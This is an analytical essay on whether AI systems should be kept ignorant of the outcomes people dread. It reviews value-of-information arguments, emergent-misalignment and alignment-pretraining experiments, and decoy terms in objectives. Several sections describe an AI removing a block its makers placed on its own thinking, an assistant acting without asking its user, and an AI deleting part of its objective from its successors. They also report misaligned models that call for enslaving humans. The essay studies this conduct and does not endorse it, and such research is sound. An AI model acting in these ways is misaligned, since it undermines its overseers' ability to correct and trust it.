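In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms spells out what the proof assumes. Looking must not change anything that matters to the decision, as it does in a film he mentions, where Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow question the assumption that an agent can tell exactly what it has learned. They imagine a glance at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in 60 directions. If the hand points to 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the glance favours "even" when the truth is odd, and likewise favours "odd" when the truth is even. Someone betting on odd or even should therefore not look. The example works only if people can't tell which three positions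 the glance has left open, a claim philosophers dispute.

Ignorance can also be an advantage when others know about it. A bank clerk who doesn't know the combination of the safe is of little use to a robber, so the bank puts up a sign saying that the staff can't open it. Learning the combination wouldn't harm the clerk directly, but it could give robbers a reason to threaten her.

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz gives a purer case, in which the information has nothing to do with the decision. Someone can look out of the window to check for rain before choosing one of two boxes. A reliable predictor has put 1 dollar in the black box if she expected them to look, and 2 dollars in the white box if she did not. The chooser thinks both predictions equally likely. If they don't look, they will take the white box, which has an expected value of 1 dollar. If they look, they will become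 confident that she predicted it and take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by their present estimate. This assumes causal decision theory, which judges actions by what they cause.

An AI known to be ignorant of what people dread might be a poor target for extortion, just as a clerk who doesn't know a safe's combination is a poor target for robbery. But an extortionist, unlike the robber, can supply the missing knowledge by telling the AI what the threat is and how much people would hate it. The AI's ignorance would therefore protect it only if it also refused to learn from the threat. Others would also have to be able to verify that ignorance, since an AI that could look secretly would learn what people dread and still be protected.

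*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives other reasons why an AI might not value learning. Designers might build it to pay special attention to the worst case, and such an agent can reject evidence because it might mislead. So can an agent that uses ranges of probability where it lacks the information for exact ones. An AI might also doubt its own ability to update, since perfect updating is too hard to compute in general and any physical machine can go wrong. Even a small doubt makes it rational to refuse free information in at least one situation.

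Neth challenges the hope that an AI unsure of people's preferences will always let them overrule it. In his main example, an assistant called Rob is 90 per cent sure that Alice would like an expensive hotel. Booking it outright has an expected value of 40. Asking her first and doing what she says is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. But if there is more than about a 1.2 per cent chance that her answer will mislead Rob, booking without asking has the higher expected value. Even then, Rob wouldn't expect to lose by hearing her answer if Rob were free to ignore it. An AI could therefore want to know what people dread without intending to act on their objections.

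These exceptions show that an agent will sometimes refuse evidence, but designers need it to refuse evidence about one subject every time.

### Objectives that give no reason to find out

Designers could instead choose an objective for which the information is worthless. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for this. A fact has value of information if the system could raise its expected score by letting its decision depend on that fact as well as everything it already observes.

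To apply the test, designers draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and add an arrow from the fact to the system's decision. They then ask whether knowing the fact could still help predict the part of the system's score that the decision affects, given the decision and the system's other observations. If the diagram rules this out, the fact is worthless to the system whatever numbers are attached to the diagram. Otherwise, the fact is valuable for at least some numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, no test based on the diagram alone can do better.

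Their example is a university that uses an AI to predict applicants' grades. In the diagram, race affects which school an applicant attended, the school affects their education, and their education determines their grade. Gender affects none of these. The AI sees each applicant's school and gender. Gender doesn't help it predict the grade, and race wouldn't either, because race adds no information about the grade once the school is known. But if the university hides the school to make the predictions fairer, race becomes useful. In the same way, designers who hide patients' care forms from a medical AI may give it a reason to study the patients' letters.

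A system that designs bridges to a fixed specification, and is scored by a computer program, passes the test. Fear of falling influenced the people who wrote the specification, but the system already has the specification, so learning about the fear would not improve its score. If people score the bridges by how safe the bridges feel, the fear affects the score directly, and learning about it would help. Pretraining on human text fails the test badly, because knowing what people dread helps a model predict what they write.

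A system that passes the test may still learn a fact by accident, because it doesn't avoid facts that are merely worthless to it. Designers also have to know the causal structure, and Everitt and colleagues warn that unexpected correlations can give a system access to information its designers meant to withhold. The test also covers only a single decision. Over many decisions, the bridge-designing AI might find that it gets more computing time when its operators are worried about a collapse, and then knowing what they dread would be useful to it.

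### Would a block last?

If knowing a fact would help an AI meet its objective, blocking the AI from learning that fact works against the objective. The medical AI expects to gain 3 by reading a form that is always right, so it would remove a block on reading the form if removing it reduced that gain by only 1.

Designers could make the AI dislike knowing, much as a reader of detective stories may not want to hear who did it. A penalty of 5 for reading the form lowers the expected value of reading it from 7 to 2, below the 4 expected from not reading, so the AI prefers not to read it. But the penalty has to exceed the gain from reading in every case. If the stakes were a hundred times higher, reading would gain 300, and a penalty of 5 would be too small to stop it. The AI could also avoid the penalty by building a substitute for knowing that the designers' definition of "knowing" doesn't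 cover.

Lorec (2024), in *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, thinks that a capable AI would remove a block on its thinking even if it shared its makers' values. In Lorec's scenario, an AI's makers have blocked it from thinking about distant superintelligences, which might otherwise take control of it by influencing its reasoning. The AI reads a science fiction story about an intruder who may not be human, and begins to wonder whether its makers are who they seem to be. It then notices that it can't think properly about distant superintelligences. It sees that its makers probably installed the block with good intentions, but that a hostile superintelligence could have installed it to hide its own interference, so it feels obliged to remove the block and check.

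This argument assumes a good deal.

- The AI can notice the block and has enough access to its own workings to remove it. A system whose weights it can't change might notice the block and be stuck with it, although it might still be able to get the answer from another system.
- Even a small suspicion outweighs the makers' apparent wishes. An AI that put more weight on those wishes would leave the block in place and report it.
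- It has no safer way to check. The makers could tell it about the block from the start, explain the reason and let it examine the records.
- Looking is less dangerous than not looking. In Lorec's own example this is doubtful, because thinking about the superintelligences is what would expose the AI to them.

Lorec admits to having only one scenario and that there are obvious, valid objections to generalising from it. Lorec instead recommends making the AI's defences against such influence trustworthy, but has no idea how to do it.

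Two of these assumptions look more plausible if the block hides what people dread. Thinking about pain doesn't expose an AI to attack by pain, so checking seems safer. Suspicion is also more natural, just as a new nurse who found the page headed "never do this" cut out of every patient's file would have reason to wonder who had removed it and why. An AI that cares about people might reason in the same way, and its makers would have to convince it that nobody was preparing to use it to hurt people. An indifferent AI would have less reason to check, but designers could hardly rely on indifference for safety.

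### A fixed secret and a growing learner

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a related proposal in 2021. He worried that an AI trained to answer questions might learn to predict what a person would say instead of answering honestly. Developers could try to prevent this by hiding facts about people, or details of the training, from the AI, so that answering honestly would be easier to learn than predicting what people would say.

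He thought this probably wasn't a good approach. Some information would inevitably leak, because the things people make reveal how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. A moderate leak might be harmless, but it would make him quite uncomfortable. More broadly, he objected that safety would depend on keeping a fixed set of facts hidden from an increasingly sophisticated learner. He compared this to "security through obscurity", which means protecting a computer system by hoping attackers won't find out how it works.

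Cryptographers avoid the problem by using a secret key that they can lengthen. In a well-designed system, each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the defender can keep ahead of faster computers with little extra computation. What people dread doesn't get more complicated as the learner improves. Christiano saw more hope in an approach closer to cryptography, in which other AI systems take part in the training and make it more complicated as the learner improves. He said he was "not nearly that desperate yet", but might reconsider hiding information if other approaches turned out to be dead ends.

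## Whether knowing what is bad makes bad behaviour more likely

Keeping a system ignorant of what people disvalue takes substantial resources, and some of the information still gets through, so it matters whether ignorance would make the system safer. Arbital uses the term "shalt-not backfire" for the worry that identifying a bad outcome to a system moves its design closer to one that causes that outcome.

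One way to define "closer" is by the number of instructions needed to turn the present system into a harmful one. If the system contains V, putting a minus sign in front of it is enough. Otherwise somebody has to supply a description of what people dread. In this sense, knowing what is bad almost certainly does bring a system closer to harmful behaviour, but a change that takes few instructions isn't necessarily likely. Hardly any pharmacists poison people, for example, even though knowing the fatal doses of their drugs would make it easy.

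People who accept the claim can still disagree about what follows from it. Some may think knowledge of what is bad is always a risk, because a system that has it needs only a small change to behave badly, and bugs, odd training data or attackers will sometimes cause that change. If they are right, adding descriptions of bad behaviour to a model's training data should make it behave worse, and removing them should make it behave better. Others may think the knowledge is harmless unless something makes the bad behaviour a goal, so designers should work on the objective. If they are right, two models with the same knowledge should behave well or badly depending on what their training favours.

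### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

The best-known evidence is an unintended effect of fine-tuning, reported in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026, the journal version of work first released in February 2025). The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security hole in it and no comment. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also started giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, saying that AIs should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology and recommending crimes. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

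In their main result, 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, against none from the original GPT-4o. One question asked what the model would do as ruler of the world. The rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that it was only 6 per cent on a wider set of 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

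Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and training a model to comply with harmful requests made it obedient but not broadly malicious. In the most informative control, the training data contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. The broad malice largely disappeared. Betley and colleagues infer that the intent the training data imply matters, not just their content. This result counts against the view that knowledge is the hazard, because both models were trained on the same pretraining text and then the same code.

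The training data don't have to name anything bad either. Betley and colleagues got a similar result by training on lists of numbers that a model had written when told to be evil, with those instructions removed before training. The lists contained many numbers with bad associations, such as 666, which may explain the result. But *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that number sequences from a misaligned model can pass on its misalignment even after researchers delete every number with a known bad association.

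How often emergent misalignment appears depends on the model. Betley and colleagues found it nearly absent in weaker models and present in about half the answers of GPT-4.1, a 2025 successor to GPT-4o. They also found it in a model that had only been pretrained, so later safety training isn't the cause. The hazard reading would predict a rise with ability, since better models know more about villainy. But better models also generalise better from hints, and the trend is not reliable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can damage a model's behaviour somewhat. It found no emergent misalignment in seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. When Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the original data, insecure code produced 1.8 to 5.2 per cent misaligned answers, while the "educational"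 version, which should have produced fewer, produced 4.5 to 8.0 per cent.

### Adding and subtracting a villain

Insecure code doesn't describe enslaving anyone, so the model must have learned the idea elsewhere. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for it inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal state into many components, each with its own direction. They fitted it on pretraining text, then checked which of its 2.1 million components became more active after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice.

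To find out which of these components actually caused the behaviour, they used them as steering vectors. With v as a component's direction and α as a number, the model's internal state h becomes

h + αv

The component that stood out responded most strongly, in ordinary text, to the speech of morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. A model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, for example, had proposed robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Several of the other influential components were related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that training on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give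 them.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this on four open models. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, adding a single component made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning on bad advice. Adding components picked at random from those that had shifted had almost no effect in the three models where the researchers tried it.

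They then searched a million web pages for text that activated the harmful components, and found stories about dark villains, accounts of domination and a lot of cynical opinion writing. Training on such text mostly made the models incoherent, which suggests that exposure to it is not enough to make them misaligned. When the researchers tidied up the pages and matched them with questions before training Gemma 3, at most 4.6 per cent of its answers were misaligned, and about a third no longer made sense. When they instead trained it on new questions and answers that a language model had written using the same pages as inspiration, 10.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned and few were incoherent. Random pages used in the same way led to 4.0 per cent misaligned answers.

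So the content had some effect, but only when it showed an assistant giving the bad answers. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's role. They can't rule out that the web pages failed only because they didn't fit a chat model's usual format well.

Nadaf's result is the most favourable to the hazard reading. The experiment gave Qwen2.5, an open model not yet fine-tuned on harmful data, the same answers twice, with an introduction that called the speaker reckless the first time and careful the second. The differences in the model's internal state pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects, including code. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the reckless-versus-careful directions to the model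 without the harmful fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

Here, a model that couldn't represent the reckless character couldn't adopt it. But the same intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, so it may have blocked the original learning rather than its spread to other behaviour. The intervention also had to run during training. When Nadaf edited the weights afterwards, the tendency survived, and in the clearest case about 97 per cent of what carried it formed again inside the space that the edit had cleared. These results come from one model in a single-author preprint.

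### A reversed sign and a stock character

In the steering formula, a positive α makes a good model malicious, and a negative α makes a malicious model behave well. Flipping the sign is a small change with a large and unwelcome effect, much as in the GPT-2 accident.

The resemblance is limited because v isn't −V. The GPT-2 bug made training optimise for the lowest scores. Insecure code doesn't rank outcomes, and nothing in the later experiments searched for the lowest-ranked one. Betley and colleagues describe the harm as diffuse and "non-goal-directed". A system that really minimised V would pick the worst option it could find every time, whereas their GPT-4o avoided misaligned answers to the selected questions four times out of five. When it did misbehave, it behaved like a film villain, and a typical villain's crime, such as robbing a bank, is nowhere near the bottom of anybody's V.

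A reversed V would also lead different models towards the same outcomes, but the misaligned models behaved differently depending on their training. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code talked more about control and invading privacy, while those trained on bad advice gave more harmful advice. The three strongest components Vetter and colleagues found in Gemma 2 produced a would-be ruler of the world, a preacher of strict gender roles and a political agitator.

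The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code brought the misaligned GPT-4o back to almost no misaligned answers, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. Wang and colleagues claim this only for emergent misalignment of this kind.

Emergent misalignment is therefore a different danger from the one in Yudkowsky's essay, though not necessarily a milder one. Hiding which outcomes people rank below death would not remove the villain persona, since models learn about villains from novels, forums and role-play. Some fictional villains are sadists who deliberately keep their victims alive, and a capable system playing one could use everything it knew about what people dread, even if it had never had an explicit V.

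### Stories about AI that misbehaves

If models learn characters from their training text, a model told that it is an AI may behave like the AIs in that text. Alex Turner described this worry in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025). A commenter suggested testing it by fine-tuning a small model on gloomy writing about AI. The reply was that similar evidence already existed, and that scattering such writing through the pretraining data would be the more interesting test.

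Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens and then trained on another 50 billion in a later stage called midtraining. One version had ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, which affected 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data. The other two had ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs chose badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

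The test gave each model a scenario and two possible actions, one of them misaligned. Some questions came from articles whose scenarios the synthetic documents also covered. Others came from textbooks that the researchers had kept out of the synthetic documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
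|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

On the article questions, removing the discussion of AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 points, and adding good examples lowered it by 36. Adding the bad stories raised it by only 6 points, and did not raise it at all on the textbook questions. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so rates of 45 and 51 per cent may reflect a poor grasp of how an AI should act more than malice.

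In many of the good examples, the AI considers the misaligned action and then rejects it, so the best-behaved model was trained on more text about misbehaviour than the ordinary one. Adding the good examples and also filtering the discussion of AI gave results comparable to adding the examples alone. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledge of what is bad is itself the main problem.

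After identical post-training on conversations and preferences, the differences between the models shrank but didn't vanish. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on the bad stories now did better than the ordinary one, possibly because post-training can more easily correct a behaviour that the model already represents clearly. Good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment, and long works of fiction about virtuous AIs worked much less well than direct descriptions of their choices.

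One result does favour the view that knowing what is bad makes bad behaviour more likely. A forum version of *Alignment Pretraining* reports that harmless further fine-tuning moved the models back towards the misalignment rates they had before post-training, so those trained on text about bad AIs became more misaligned. Post-training had apparently hidden the earlier tendency without removing it.

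*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a partial replication on a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. Researchers trained copies of the model on 340 million tokens of either the good or the bad stories, then trained them in reasoning but not in safety. On the original multiple-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than in the original study. The gaps mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations and in tasks where the model acts on its own. The copy trained on bad stories scored higher than the other on a test of concern for human well-being, and lower on a test of whether it would blackmail someone. On the conversation tests, both copies did at least as well as a model trained on neither set. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment at all may have mattered more than which choice the AIs in the stories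 made.

The stories were added late, to a model already trained on web text, so the results don't show what training on different text from the start would do. They do fit the view in AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that pretraining influences alignment much less than later training does. It points out that Claude 4 mostly acts like the helpful assistant its developers trained, and not like the Terminator. But good behaviour in ordinary use is weak evidence, given what harmless fine-tuning did to the models of Tice and colleagues.

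### The same knowledge, a different choice

An experiment that separates knowledge from goals has to hold one fixed while changing the other. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI sends out trading ships, choosing one of five for each route. It can follow a charter of fair rules or pick the cheapest ship. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a large open model, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter.

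Next they fine-tuned the model on 8,192 decisions in which the fairest ship was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted both motives. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, changed to cases where the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. This time the model followed the charter 13 per cent of the time.

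In conversation, the two versions were nearly indistinguishable. Both knew the charter's clauses, and they claimed about equally often to prefer rules to profit. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheap ship anyway. Knowing the right choice evidently didn't determine what the models did. Presumably knowing the wrong one wouldn't either, although Baines and colleagues tested a greedy motive and one that designers would want, but not a cruel one.

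MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models which learned to cheat on their training tasks became misaligned more generally. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which this wider misalignment went away when documents in an earlier stage of training severed the conceptual link between this sort of cheating and being bad. The models still knew about cheating and bad behaviour, but they no longer treated one as a sign of the other.

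Most of the evidence suggests that working on what training selects reduces misbehaviour more than removing knowledge does. The educational control, the 164 examples and the severed link all changed behaviour a great deal without removing knowledge. Filtering knowledge out did help in Tice and colleagues' model, but adding good examples helped more. The hazard reading is still partly right, because these changes were so easy to make only because the model already had the alternative character or motive available. If 164 examples can select a different motive, designers can't rule out that something will select a bad one.

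There is also a part of Yudkowsky's argument that these experiments don't touch. The expected harm from a fault is

(chance that something selects a bad goal) × (harm if it does)

Studies of emergent misalignment measure how often models give bad answers. Yudkowsky wanted to limit how much harm a system could do if it went wrong, by making sure it couldn't identify anything worse than death. Such ignorance could limit the harm even if it didn't prevent any faults. To test this, researchers would have to train one model that knows which outcomes people rank below death and another that doesn't, misalign both in the same way, and compare the worst things they tried to do.

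## What an AI ignorant of the worst outcomes gets wrong, and the use of decoys

Keeping an AI ignorant of what people dread might limit the damage if it goes wrong, but it also affects the AI's decisions when it is working as intended. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay on Arbital points out that an AI whose objective treats death and everything worse alike will have no reason to choose death over something worse when those are the only options left. If a severely ill patient begged to die, the AI would refuse, because there is always some chance that the patient will enjoy life again.

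### The patient who begs to die

Suppose a good life scores 10, a painless death 0 and months of untreatable agony −1,000, and the patient has a 1 per cent chance of recovering. By people's real values, keeping the patient alive has an expected value of 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 1,000, or about −990, so death is far better. An AI that gives agony the same score as death gets 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0, or 0.1, which is slightly more than 0, so it keeps the patient alive. This is worse than being indifferent between the two options, because the AI will choose near-certain agony over death for even a minute chance of recovery.

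The commenter thinks how serious this is depends on how often such bad choices arise in reality. But the same ignorance also distorts decisions in which a good outcome is quite likely. Suppose a surgeon can choose between two operations.

| Operation | Result | Real expected value | Value to the ignorant AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% cured, 50% die painlessly | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 51% cured, 49% left in agony | −484.9 | 5.1 |

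The ignorant AI recommends the second. Doctors often weigh a small gain in survival against a risk of terrible suffering, so this mistake wouldn't be limited to rare emergencies.

Yudkowsky could reply that his task-directed AI would describe the likely results and leave the choice to its operator, the surgeon. This works if designers have removed the distinction between agony and other bad outcomes only from the AI's objective, because the AI can still write "left in agony" in its report. If they have also removed it from the world model, the report may give a 50 per cent chance of a bad outcome for the first operation and 49 per cent for the second, and the surgeon will wrongly pick the second.

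### Every missing bit doubles the options

One reply to *Thoughts on Human Models*, in which Kumar and Garrabrant argued for AI designs that don't model people, describes a more general drawback. An AI could behave in a vast number of ways, and people want only a few of them. Each bit of information about what they want halves the number of possibilities. The most useful systems will therefore be the ones that get the most bits and interpret them correctly, and they will inevitably know a lot about people.

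For example, a care home might ask an AI to choose one of 1,024 possible routines for a resident. Ten bits of information are enough to identify the right one. With only seven, the AI can narrow the choice to eight routines but has to guess among them, so it has a one in eight chance of being right.

The argument is stronger against removing all knowledge of people than against merging the worst outcomes. The earlier ranking of 20 outcomes takes about 61 bits to specify, and an AI that treats death and the five outcomes below it as equal loses only about 9.5 of them. This loss would hardly affect an AI that draws up bus timetables, but an AI that works in a hospice might need to distinguish between those six outcomes every day.

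The reply also argues that developers probably wouldn't accept the loss. It compares Apple's voice assistant Siri with Samantha, the far more capable assistant in the film *Her*, and predicts that an AI that avoids modelling people would be limited in the way Siri is. Its developer would have to compete with others whose AIs did model people. The reply describes two ways to avoid this competition: very strong coordination between countries, or a single developer suddenly getting far ahead and stopping the rest. In the second case, the AI would have to help its developer stop the others without predicting how society would react, so it could probably only carry out plans that people had already devised.

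### Ten per cent toxic text

Some experimental evidence suggests that knowing about bad behaviour can help a model avoid it. Longpre and colleagues found in 2023 that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions on most subjects. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* examines what happens when developers also correct the model's behaviour after pretraining.

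The researchers trained copies of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse. The toxic share ran from 0 to 25 per cent, and the toxic text was added to the clean text rather than replacing any of it.

The researchers then trained linear probes to detect toxic text from the models' internal representations. In models trained on 25 per cent toxic text, the probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate than in models trained on none, and more parts of the network represented toxicity very clearly. Those parts matter more than the small average gain, because developers can intervene there with the least damage to everything else.

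A toy experiment suggests why. In a network with more concepts than dimensions, some concepts have to share directions. If the directions for insults and slang overlap heavily, pushing the model away from insults will also push it away from slang. In tiny networks trained on artificial sequences, the directions for rare kinds of sequence overlapped more with the others, and adding examples of those kinds reduced the overlap.

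The table compares Olmo models whose training data contained either no toxic text or 10 per cent toxic text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and the error measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. Steering moves the model away from toxicity, and preference training teaches it to favour better answers over worse ones.

| Correction | Toxicity, clean text | Toxicity, 10% toxic | Error, clean text | Error, 10% toxic |
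|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| An instruction not to be toxic | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. After every kind of correction in the table, it was less toxic. Strong steering did more damage to the 4chan model, so comparing the two at the same steering strength is slightly unfair. But the 4chan model after weak steering was still less toxic than the clean model after strong steering, and it predicted ordinary text better. When 4chan text made up more than 10 per cent of the training data, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's.

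Training on toxic text also seems to have helped against deliberate attacks. With strong steering, attackers got harmful answers on 46 per cent of attempts from the clean model and 38.5 per cent from the model trained on toxic text. Without steering, they succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time with both.

These models are very small, and a model can recognise abuse without knowing which outcomes people rank below death. Still, the results are evidence against simply withholding whatever designers don't want a system to do, because a model that represents something clearly is easier to steer away from it. Such a model is presumably also easier to steer towards what it represents, as in the experiments with villainous personas. Designers who expect their corrections to work will care more about being able to steer a model away, but Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens when those corrections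 fail.

### Only approved effects

The task-directed AI that Yudkowsky recommends on Arbital needs no description of harm, because it avoids all large effects on the world except those its operators have approved.

Suppose a hospital asks such an AI to repair its heating. The approved effects are warmer wards, a smaller gas bill and some noise during the day. The AI predicts what each plan would change, compared with doing nothing. One plan would take electricity from the ventilators, and patients would die. The AI rejects it because deaths are a large, unapproved effect, and it doesn't need to know that deaths are bad. It would also reject a plan that cured half the patients as a side effect.

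If somebody reversed its objective, the AI would make the wards colder and look for large effects that nobody had approved. That could kill everyone, but torture would score no higher than any other effect of the same size. Yudkowsky adds that removing parts of the objective before reversing the rest wouldn't identify anything worse than paperclips either.

This protection depends on the task. If the hospital asks the AI to relieve pain, the reversed task is to cause pain. The scheme therefore suits jobs that people can describe without mentioning suffering, and it is least reassuring in places like a pain clinic.

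Measuring the size of an effect is also difficult. A calm person and a person in agony differ very little physically, whereas moving a mountain on Mars is an enormous change that hardly anyone would mind. A measure based on how much matter moves would miss the agony. Designers could instead count any unapproved change in a person's condition as large, good or bad. The AI would then need to know a lot about people's bodies and minds, but not which conditions they prefer.

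The drawback is that the AI can't do good that nobody thought of in advance. If it noticed a fire in the hospital kitchen, evacuating the building would be a large unapproved effect. Operators could approve "warn the staff", but they can't foresee everything, and anybody who asked the AI to reform a school system would struggle even to list the effects they wanted. A related worry, from the reply about bits, is that a penalty on side effects strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would probably stop the AI from doing anything. A preference for small effects provides only a few bits about what people want, but the AI would treat it as the complete answer.

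The tasks that remain are mostly technical. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests proving theorems and atomically precise manufacturing (building things with every atom in its intended place). But Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it isn't obvious how success at such tasks would lead to a good future. People, perhaps with help from other systems that don't model humans, would have to translate what they want into problems that don't refer to people. Kumar and Garrabrant also note that limits on side effects make the most sense for an AI that acts directly in the world, and such an AI probably needs a human model anyway.

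### A decoy at the bottom of the scale

Designers who can't afford any of these losses could leave the knowledge in place and add something harmless that the AI considers even worse. Yudkowsky discusses this on Arbital, using the objective

U = V + W

V is the value function, as before, and W is a decoy term that marks a piece of paper with a certain meaningless number on it as the worst possible thing. People don't care about the number, and they are unlikely to write it down by accident because it is the output of a standard scrambling function plus 17.

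The table shows what happens if W gives −1,000,000 to a universe filled with such papers. Nobody would survive in that universe, so V scores it the same as a painless death.

| Outcome | V | W | U = V + W | Everything reversed: −V − W | Only V reversed: −V + W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good life | 10 | 0 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Painless death | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Endless torture | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
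| Universe full of decoy papers | 0 | −1,000,000 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |

If a fault reverses the whole of U, the papers get the highest score and the AI fills the universe with them, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. But if the fault reverses only V, torture gets the highest score despite the decoy.

The second kind of fault is plausible if V comes from a reward model and W is a separate piece of code. A mistake in how the reward model learns from its labels would then affect only V. Designers could train the reward model itself to give the decoy its lowest score, so that a reversal of its output affects both. The decoy would still not protect against a fault deeper in the network that reversed only how it scores suffering.

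The decoy also creates a new danger. If a fault reverses only W, the objective becomes V − W, and the universe full of papers scores 1,000,000. An AI that would otherwise have worked perfectly then kills everyone to make the papers.

W must also keep getting worse with every additional paper. If it depended only on whether such a paper existed, a reversed AI could write one, gain the full 1,000,000 points and use all its remaining resources to minimise V. The decoy works only if a reversed AI always gains more points by turning a tonne of matter into these papers than by using it for torture.

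Stuart Armstrong has suggested another way to survive a sign error. Suppose a function v scores outcomes from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the AI controls a switch X, which it can set to 1 or −1. Its objective is X × v. To maximise this, it sets the switch to 1 and brings about the best outcome, for a score of 1. If a fault makes it minimise the objective instead, it sets the switch to −1 and still brings about the best outcome, for a score of −1. This is neater than a decoy because the faulty AI does something good, rather than something lethal but short of the worst outcome. But it doesn't help if the fault is inside v, and the AI remains open to extortion.

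### Why the AI would remove its decoy

Yudkowsky thinks the simple decoy would fail because an AI that can revise its objective would delete W. The AI would work out that W itself is almost the only thing that could cause those papers to exist, either through a sign error or because an extortionist knew about W.

Suppose the AI thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a fault will reverse its whole objective. If it keeps W, the fault would produce the papers, an expected loss of 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1 on its own scale. If it builds a successor without W, the fault would produce torture, an expected loss of 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001. The AI judges both outcomes by U, its present objective, so it prefers the successor without W. People, who judge by V, would want W to stay because they would much rather have the papers than the torture.

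Researchers call an objective reflectively consistent if an AI pursuing it would want to keep it. Most objectives are, but U is a rare exception. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, would want to keep that objective because it expects more paperclips if its successors want them too.

To fix this, Yudkowsky proposes a different decoy, an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once in the history of the universe if nothing prevented it. It might be a particular pattern of craters on a lifeless planet. Deleting W would no longer prevent the event, so the AI would want its successors to keep W and go on preventing it.

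That takes some effort, and the amount depends on the weight of W. If one occurrence of the crater pattern scored −1,000,000, lowering its probability by one in 100,000 would be worth 10 points to the AI, as much as the difference between a good life and death. It might sacrifice a great deal to guard empty planets. Yudkowsky therefore says designers would have to set the weight so that the AI makes only a small effort to prevent something easily preventable. But if they set it too low, a reversed AI will prefer torture to craters. The AI might also find a way to prevent the event permanently, and would then have its old reason to delete W.

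### Threats to burn money

A decoy is supposed to divert extortion as well as sign errors, since an extortionist would threaten to make the papers instead of hurting people. But writing a number on paper takes almost no effort, so if the AI considers one such paper worse than torture, anyone can threaten to make one and demand almost anything from the AI.

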